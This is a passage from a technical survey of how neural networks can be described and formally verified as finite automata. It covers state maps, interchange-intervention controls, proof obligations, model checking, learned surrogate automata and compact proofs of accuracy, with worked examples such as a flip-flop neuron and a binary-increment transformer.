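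The experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps in practice, even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones had learned the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. In a smaller network trained on the equality task, a rotation worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference disappeared with a nonlinear map, so it isn't good evidence about where the network stores the variable.

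The theorem is less of a concern for a network that has become a finite machine. When training merges states, different strings lead to the same vector, so the second assumption fails. The two-neuron parity network reaches only three vectors, and no map, however complicated, can recover a count modulo 4 from them. In general, a map can compute less from the states of a network that discards details of its past inputs. The theorem is more of a concern for transformers, because Sutter and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, transformer layers almost surely keep all inputs distinct at initialisation.

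### Limiting the map and testing it elsewhere

One response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues found that when the map was a rotation, the score for the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. With the most flexible map, the score was nearly perfect from the start. They lean towards the result from rotations, which are linear, but say they can't formally justify the preference. A strict limit can also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude, and a rotation can't separate the two.

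Earlier researchers had the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task the network never learned. Their proposals included measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and penalising the probe for its description length. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved.

Testing on new data helps, but how much it helps depends on which data researchers hold out. The flexible maps worked on unseen sentences of the same kind, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. For state maps, a comparable test would be to fit $\psi$ on short strings, freeze it, and check the one-step equation on much longer ones.

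Geiger and colleagues accept that a system can easily count as implementing an algorithm, but they set a higher standard for explanation. On their view, a good algorithmic explanation predicts what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by first judging each pair "same" or "different", the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map contrived to fit the original examples gives no reason to expect that. This answer is reasonable, though it makes the quality of an explanation depend on which new cases one cares about.

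Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that interchange accuracy compares only final outputs, so it doesn't confirm that the intermediate steps match. They propose four conditions, each of which may fail with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on typical inputs.

| | One component at a time | All components up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare internal values | translating after the network's step agrees with translating before it and applying the model's step | translating the network's value agrees with running the model from the start |
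| Replace internal values | substituting the model's step leaves the network's output unchanged | substituting all the model's steps so far leaves it unchanged |

The top-left condition is the one-step equation, applied to a layer and checked on a sample of inputs. The right-hand column is needed because small errors can accumulate over many components. Replacement also requires a map from the model's values back to network activations. But a map that decodes the whole input and runs the model on it would pass both conditions in the top row, so the map's complexity must also be limited.

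### Clusters in an untrained network

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows how much a single control can change the interpretation of a result. The data came from hidden Markov models with four hidden states, six symbols and the same transition probabilities. The symbols revealed the hidden state clearly in an easy setting, less clearly in a medium one and barely in a hard one. In each setting, X trained five two-layer transformers until their predictions were nearly as good as an ideal observer's.

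X then sorted each network's activations into four clusters and used labelled data to match clusters with hidden states. With this map fixed, X measured how often one cluster followed another in new sequences and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. These are the average errors, given as Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled cluster labels |
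|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy setting, an untrained network did nearly as well as the trained one, so most of the recovered structure must come from the input and the architecture, even though the result looks like a clear success compared with shuffled labels. Training made a clear difference only in the medium setting. Clustering the last four symbols directly was also a misleading control, because its error of 1.032 in the easy setting would have made the trained network look far better than it was.

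Linear probes for belief states had the same problem. In the easy setting, a probe on the trained networks explained 92.5% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs, but probes on untrained networks had almost the same error. In the medium and hard settings, predictions from the last four symbols were more accurate than the probe on the trained networks. High probe accuracy on a simple hidden Markov model is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to track beliefs.

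X also replaced activations with others from the same cluster or a different one. In the easy setting, a different-cluster replacement changed the output distribution by 0.236 on average, and a same-cluster replacement by 0.009. In the hard setting, both changes were tiny. The test provides limited independent evidence because the activations apparently come from the last layer, where nearby vectors give similar predictions almost automatically, whether or not the clusters behave like machine states.

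Four states may also be the wrong target, because even in the easy setting an ideal observer could identify the current hidden state only 55.7% of the time. A good predictor therefore has to track beliefs about the state instead. The failure in the hard setting shows only that four clusters don't describe the network, which may still have regular structure.

### When a flat automaton explains too little

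Some behaviour has an exact minimal automaton that is too large to explain anything. In Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, the task is binary increment, in which a transformer reads an $n$-bit number and writes the next one. After reading the input, an automaton must be in a different state for each number, because each requires a different answer, so it needs at least $2^n$ states, or more than 16 million for 24 bits. A state map onto this automaton would amount to a list of all the numbers.

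A much shorter description uses three variables for each output bit. $B$ is the original bit. $C$ is the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to the right of $B$ are 1. $Y$ is the output, which is 1 if exactly one of $B$ and $C$ is 1. It works like this on 1011:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 1100, so 11 becomes 12. The same small rule applies at every position and for every $n$. Like Chalmers's combinatorial automata, this description gives the parts of the state separate roles, which a flat list of states would not show.

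Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on numbers of 8 to 24 bits and got perfect accuracy on held-out numbers. They then used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in a single direction of the 128-dimensional activations. These are the interchange accuracies for 16 bits, where chance is 0.5.

| Variable | Where it scored highest | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
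| Original bit | first attention layer | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Carry | first feedforward layer | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Output | second feedforward layer | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The untrained scores are far below the perfect ones that Sutter and colleagues got from untrained language models. The tasks differ, but restricting the map to one direction probably explains much of the difference. Probes recovered all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swaps along the probes' directions scored only 0.68 to 0.82, so a direction from which a classifier can read a variable is not always the one the network uses. In a network trained to subtract 1, the original bit still scored 0.97, while the carry and output fell to 0.54 and 0.52.

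The carry result is the most informative. The output variable comes from the last feedforward layer, where it is almost the answer itself, so a high score there is unsurprising.

A control with the wrong specification is harder to interpret. When Lu and colleagues replaced the output rule with AND or OR, the score for $Y$ fell to 0.52 or 0.54, but the scores for $B$ and $C$ stayed the same. By the paper's definition, the scores for $B$ and $C$ should have fallen too, because each score compares the network's final output with the specification's. With AND, for example, the network's output after a perfect swap of $B$ would match the specification's only when $B$ and $C$ are both 0.

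Lu and colleagues also trained recurrent networks of the same size, and the best got only 7% of the 16-bit numbers right. They attribute this to the exponential number of states, but $2^{16}$ states require only 16 bits of memory. Their LSTM had 223 units and stored two numbers per unit, so it had far more memory than it needed. More likely, training failed to find weights that solve the task.

### A checklist of controls

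No single control detects every trivial map, so a claim that a network runs a particular machine needs several.

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Choose the allowed maps and the number of states before seeing the results | a map that does the computing itself |
| Repeat the whole procedure on untrained networks | structure that comes from the input or the architecture |
| Shuffle the state labels | a match that arises by chance |
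| Try to predict the states from the last few letters, and from the network's current output | a "state" that is only recent input or the next answer |
| Test a wrong machine of similar size | a procedure that fits any machine |
| Hold out longer strings or new symbols, not just random examples | a map that memorised its training data |
| Compare the mapped state after each step with the machine's next state | right answers that the network reaches by another route |
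| Swap only the part of the activations that supposedly carries the state, and do so before the last layer | information that is present but unused |
| Compare the flat automaton with a description in separate variables | a correct table that is too large to explain anything |

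## Proving properties of a network through its state map

Most of these controls test a state map on a sample of the network's states, but a proof has to cover every state in the invariant set and every allowed input. The definition of a homomorphism makes this manageable by breaking the proof into a few separate claims.

### The proof obligations

In the region-by-region form of the definition, each machine state $q$ has a nonempty region $X_q$ of the network's state space. We take these regions to be closed, bounded and disjoint, and write $U_\sigma$ for the set of inputs that encode the letter $\sigma$. This leaves three kinds of claims to prove, known as proof obligations.

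- Start: the network's initial state lies in the region for the machine's start state.
- Step: for every $q$ and $\sigma$, if $x \in X_q$ and $u \in U_\sigma$, then $f(x,u) \in X_{\delta(q,\sigma)}$.
- Output: everywhere in $X_q$, the network gives the output that the machine gives at $q$.

The step obligations make the union of the regions an invariant set and the map from regions to machine states a homomorphism. Together with the other two kinds of obligation, they imply, by the earlier induction, that the network and the automaton agree on every string. A machine with $n$ states and $k$ letters has $nk$ step obligations. Parity has four, whereas there are more than $10^{30}$ binary strings of length 100.

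### A full check on one neuron

Take the flip-flop neuron of Knorozova and Ronca with recurrent weight 2, so that

$$f(x,v) = \tanh(2x + v).$$

Let the band $[-1, -0.707]$ stand for "low" and $[0.707, 1]$ for "high". An input $v$ counts as "read" if it is between −0.53 and 0.53, as "set" if it is at least 2.89, and as "reset" if it is at most −2.89. Other inputs encode no letter.

Since $\tanh$ is increasing, the new state is smallest when $x$ and $v$ are both smallest, and largest when both are largest. We can therefore check each obligation using only the ends of the intervals.

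| State and letter | Range of $2x+v$ | New state | Required band |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, read | 0.884 to 2.53 | 0.708 to 0.987 | high |
| low, set | 0.89 upwards | 0.711 to 1 | high |
| high, set | 4.304 upwards | 0.999 to 1 | high |

Changing the signs of both $x$ and $v$ changes the sign of the result, so the three remaining step obligations follow by symmetry. The other obligations also hold if the neuron starts at −1 and outputs 1 when its state is positive and 0 otherwise. For strings of any length, the neuron therefore outputs 1 exactly when the most recent "set" or "reset" was a "set". The tightest case is reading in the high band, where the new state lies only about 0.001 inside the edge, which is still thousands of times the rounding error of a 32-bit number.

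### Searching a finite graph

Once the obligations hold, we can check other properties without going back to the network. Suppose we want to prove that the output is 1 only if a "set" has arrived since the last "reset". We write the property as a second automaton, a monitor with the states "none" and "some", and run it alongside the flip-flop.

The pair starts at (low, none). "Read" and "reset" leave it there, and "set" takes it to (high, some). From there, "read" and "set" change nothing, and "reset" returns it to (low, none). None of these steps reaches the forbidden pair, (high, none), so the property holds for every string. This kind of search is called model checking. With $n$ machine states and $m$ monitor states, it visits at most $nm$ pairs.

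If the search reaches a forbidden pair, the path to it gives an input string on which the network fails. For example, when given the false claim "the output is never 1 twice in a row", the search returns "set, read". Because the state map is exact, the neuron is certain to output 1 twice in a row on this string.

### Making an obligation fail

If the range for "read" is widened to ±0.6, an input of −0.6 takes the neuron from the inner edge of the high band to $\tanh(0.814) \approx 0.672$, which is outside the band. This failure does occur when the network runs. A neuron that starts at 1 and receives −0.6 at every step goes through 0.885, 0.825, 0.781, 0.746 and 0.712. It leaves the high band on the sixth step, so a test with five consecutive reads would not reveal the failure. It enters the low band on the thirteenth step, and the stored bit is lost.

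Lowering the weight has a similar effect. With the original bands and inputs, a weight of 1.99 is already too small because the lowest new state on "read" drops to 0.705. Knorozova and Ronca note that "read" tolerates the widest range of inputs when the edges of the bands come from the points where $\tanh(wx)$ has slope 1. This puts the inner edges at $\pm\sqrt{1-1/w}$.

| Weight $w$ | Inner edge of the high band | "Read" allowed within | "Set" from |
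|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.408 | ±0.056 | 1.634 |
| 1.5 | 0.577 | ±0.207 | 2.159 |
| 2 | 0.707 | ±0.532 | 2.882 |
| 3 | 0.816 | ±1.303 | 4.147 |

A larger weight makes the memory more robust, but changing it takes a stronger input. At weight 1, the range for "read" shrinks to nothing.

An obligation can fail even when the network is correct. If we had chosen $[0.9, 1]$ as the high band for weight 2, an input of −0.53 would have taken the state 0.9 to 0.854, which is below the band, and the proof would have failed although the neuron works. We can fix this by choosing other regions or by letting a region lead to several regions on the same letter. The second change gives a graph that contains every run of the network and possibly some extra ones. If the search finds no forbidden state, the property still holds, but a path to a forbidden state may be one that the network never takes.

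### What is decidable, and at what cost

We could check the obligations by hand for one neuron, and a computer can check them for a ReLU network whose regions and input sets are given by linear inequalities. Each neuron is either off, receiving a sum $z \le 0$ and outputting 0, or on, receiving $z > 0$ and outputting $z$. The claim that some state in a region steps outside the target region therefore becomes a formula about linear inequalities, and the obligation holds if the formula has no solution. Bollig proves that deciding whether such formulas have solutions is NP-complete, so confirming that they have none is coNP-complete. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, roughly because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ combinations of off and on.

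If the step is linear, the problem reduces to linear programming, which takes polynomial time. The linear recurrent layers described earlier have a linear step when each letter has a fixed matrix.

For $\tanh$, the general question is open. Bollig shows that deciding statements about networks that may use $\tanh$, the sigmoid function, ReLU and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is equivalent to Tarski's unsolved exponential function problem, which is whether an algorithm can decide statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials. This doesn't affect the flip-flop check, which needed only that $\tanh$ is increasing.

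Finding the regions is harder than checking them. Bollig's undecidability proof for ReLU recurrent networks builds networks that track the exact state probabilities of a randomised automaton. No algorithm can always tell whether such an automaton accepts some string with at least a given probability. So for some networks, no exact map with linear regions onto a finite automaton preserves the network's yes-or-no answers. If every network had such a map, we could list all candidate automata and sets of regions, check each in turn, and eventually answer the undecidable question. The difficulty disappears when each neuron outputs only 0 or 1, because $n$ neurons then have at most $2^n$ states and a search can cover them all.

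Some tools look for suitable regions automatically. The method in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) infers invariants that turn a question about a recurrent network into simpler questions about networks without recurrence. The prototype was orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools, but it verifies a property only over a chosen span of time.

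### Checking a surrogate

If nobody can find regions that work, a weaker option is to learn an automaton from the network's answers and check that instead. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, do the learning and the checking together. The user supplies an automaton $A$ that accepts every string the network is permitted to accept. Angluin's L* algorithm queries the network and proposes a surrogate automaton $H$. The procedure then repeats these steps:

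1. Search for a string that $H$ accepts and $A$ rejects.
2. If there is one, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, report a violation. If not, $H$ misdescribes the network, and L* uses the string to correct it.
3. If there is none, draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. Give any such string to L*. If none turns up, report that the property holds.

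A reported violation is certain, because the network itself has accepted the string. A report that the property holds has a weaker meaning. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, a random string has a chance below $\varepsilon$ of being one that the network wrongly accepts. In the experiments $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.0005, which requires 16,588 random strings in the first round and about 1,386 more in each later one. The growing sample keeps the total chance of a false pass, over all rounds, below $\gamma$. (For plain random sampling, the paper's formula swaps the roles of $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, which makes no difference when they are equal.)

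This guarantee allows infinitely many mistakes. In one surrogate, Khmelnitsky and colleagues noticed that the letters $abce$ formed a loop. They tested strings made of $n$ copies of $abce$ followed by $e$, for $n$ from 1 to 100, and the network wrongly accepted all of them. With five equally likely letters, strings of this form have a total probability of at most 0.00032, whatever the distribution of lengths. A network that made only these mistakes would therefore meet the 0.0005 standard.

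They compared three methods on 30 LSTMs, each trained on a random automaton, with 138 properties in all.

| Method | Properties with a mistake found | Average time | Average length of the failing string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Combined procedure | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

Random sampling found slightly more mistakes, but its long random strings contain little information about the cause. Khmelnitsky and colleagues used the combined procedure's short strings to find repeating patterns like $abce$ in 81 of 109 cases.

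Even a very crude surrogate can expose a mistake. In a second experiment, seven LSTMs learned to recognise sequences of people who could have passed on an infection, with an average test accuracy of 99%. For each network, a two-state surrogate revealed a mistake on a string of length 2, in under half a second on average.

The method in the table's second row uses Mayr and Yovine's version of L*, described earlier, which has a "probably approximately correct" statistical guarantee. If the extracted automaton provably satisfies a property, then with high confidence the network violates it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random strings. L* may never finish when the network's language isn't regular, so Mayr and Yovine also limit the number of states and the length of queries. If the learner stops because it hit a limit, the automaton it returns hasn't passed the final test and doesn't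 have this guarantee.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to sequences of numbers, such as daily prices. A register automaton can store a few past values in registers and compare new ones with them, so it can read the numbers without first dividing them into letters. For a fixed number of registers, the paper's algorithm checks in polynomial time whether any sufficiently small change to a sequence, including a change of length, alters the automaton's answer. The check is exact for the automaton but gives only a statistical guarantee for the network.

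### Verified controllers

When a network controls a system, the property to be proved usually concerns the network and its environment together. Carr, Jansen and Topcu study recurrent policies for partially observable Markov decision processes, in which actions have random effects and the controller receives only partial information about the state. They extract a finite controller from the trained policy, combine it with the decision process, and use a model checker to calculate, for example, the probability of reaching a goal without a collision.

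The result is exact for the finite controller in the modelled environment, but the original network may behave differently. In one of Koul and colleagues' synthetic tasks, the original network had perfect accuracy, while the discretised version with the shortest codes reached 98%. Their transition tables come from test runs, so a proof would also need a rule for transitions that those runs did not cover. Deploying the finite controller instead of the network is one way to avoid the mismatch between them.

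### Proofs built from explanations

A proof can also use an explanation that is only roughly right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on a network's average accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. They measure the length of a proof by how much computation it takes to run the program.

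In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found from the weights that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. If the other three numbers are all one below the largest, the largest gets only about 53% of the attention, so a proof has to deal with close cases like this.

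| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | about $2^{47}$ |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | about $2^{25}$ |
| Also use the explanation of how each works | 70.2% | about $2^{21}$ |

The second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and derives a bound for the rest. It takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its overall bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third takes even less computation, but its bound is much weaker.

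The loss comes from what the explanation leaves out. One simple pattern in the attention weights was about 600 times as strong as the next, but the remainder isn't zero. Without knowing how the parts of the remainder combine, one must assume that their errors all add up. If ten parts each contribute an error of up to 0.1, the worst case is a total error of 1.0, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to compact proofs of larger networks.

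A homomorphism avoids the problem because it leaves nothing unexplained. Checking its short list of conditions also covers strings of every length, whereas these proofs cover a fixed number of inputs. But the proofs still give a useful bound when the explanation is only approximate, and they apply to transformers.

Later papers extend the method to other networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine group elements. It obtained bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of its models. For the rest, the explanation may be incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to bound a feedforward layer's behaviour without running the layer on every input, using time proportional to its number of weights. It explains the layer as approximating an integral. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025)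 uses compact proofs to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for the automated discovery of circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build such a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes several layers' activations with one set of features. The error after each layer is at most the previous error times the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, plus the new error introduced at that layer. If every layer could double a difference, ten layers could multiply the first error by up to 1,024. Much of the new error arises where several features reach the same neuron, because the neuron's response to their sum isn't the sum of its responses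 to each.

### Axioms checked on samples

Palumbo and colleagues took the idea for their four conditions from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing programs through simplified versions of their values. The conditions involve matching or replacing components, either one at a time or all together up to a given point. An analyst can test a condition without a proof by running the network on test inputs, counting how often the condition fails, and computing a confidence interval for the failure rate. This takes little compute and works for any network small enough to run, but the result holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs.

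Testing a state map on sampled steps gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, and the gap grows with the number of steps the network runs. Suppose we check the one-step equation on 10,000 independently sampled steps and find no failures. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Palumbo and colleagues use, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 0.037% for the failure rate. If that rate applies at every step, adding the upper limit over 1,000 steps gives a chance of up to 37% of at least one failure. Beyond about 2,700 steps, the sum exceeds 100% and the bound is useless.

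Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a two-block transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. By their account, the first block parses the formula into clauses and the second tries different true/false assignments for the variables.

### From small networks to language models

All the networks with proofs or statistical guarantees described here are small. The transformers of Gross and colleagues have 8,320 weights each. The LSTMs of Khmelnitsky and colleagues have up to four layers of up to 600 units each, but their method only queries the network, so the computation it needs depends more on how complicated the network's behaviour is than on its number of weights. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) verifies recurrent image classifiers on two standard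 benchmarks, CIFAR10 and MNIST strokes. Its guarantee is local, meaning that no small change to a particular input changes the answer. Even for this local guarantee, approximation errors accumulate from step to step, so the method splits the possible values at the most important steps to keep the bounds tight.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two transformers with an idealised form of attention are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require memory exponential in the size of the transformers. They also cite a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers with ordinary softmax attention if their precision is finite but has no fixed limit. Real models have fixed precision, which makes the problem decidable in principle, but it is still at least as hard as any problem solvable in nondeterministic exponential time. These are worst-case results, and a particular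 trained model might be easier to check.

A frontier language model raises three further difficulties. One is the input encoding. A property of token sequences needs no further encoding, because tokens are already discrete. But a useful property might depend on whether the user has given permission for something, which people can express in countless ways. Someone would have to define which texts count as permission, and the proof wouldn't cover mistakes in that definition.

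The number of states is another obstacle. Tracking just 20 independent yes-or-no facts takes 1,048,576 states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that makes about $10^{11}$ step obligations, each of which concerns the whole network. If each fact updates without reference to the others, 20 separate two-state maps would need only 4 million obligations. A transformer also has no single running state on which to define these maps, unless it writes the state out as text.

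Finally, a proof needs a precisely stated property. As Bollig points out, if we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise them. Partial specifications are easier to write. In XML, a nested markup format, a finite automaton can check that every opening tag from a fixed list is eventually followed by a matching closing tag, even though it can't recognise valid XML as a whole. To prove that property, the map only has to preserve what the property depends on. Robustness and fairness also have precise definitions for classifiers, but Bollig leaves open what a useful specification for transformers would be.
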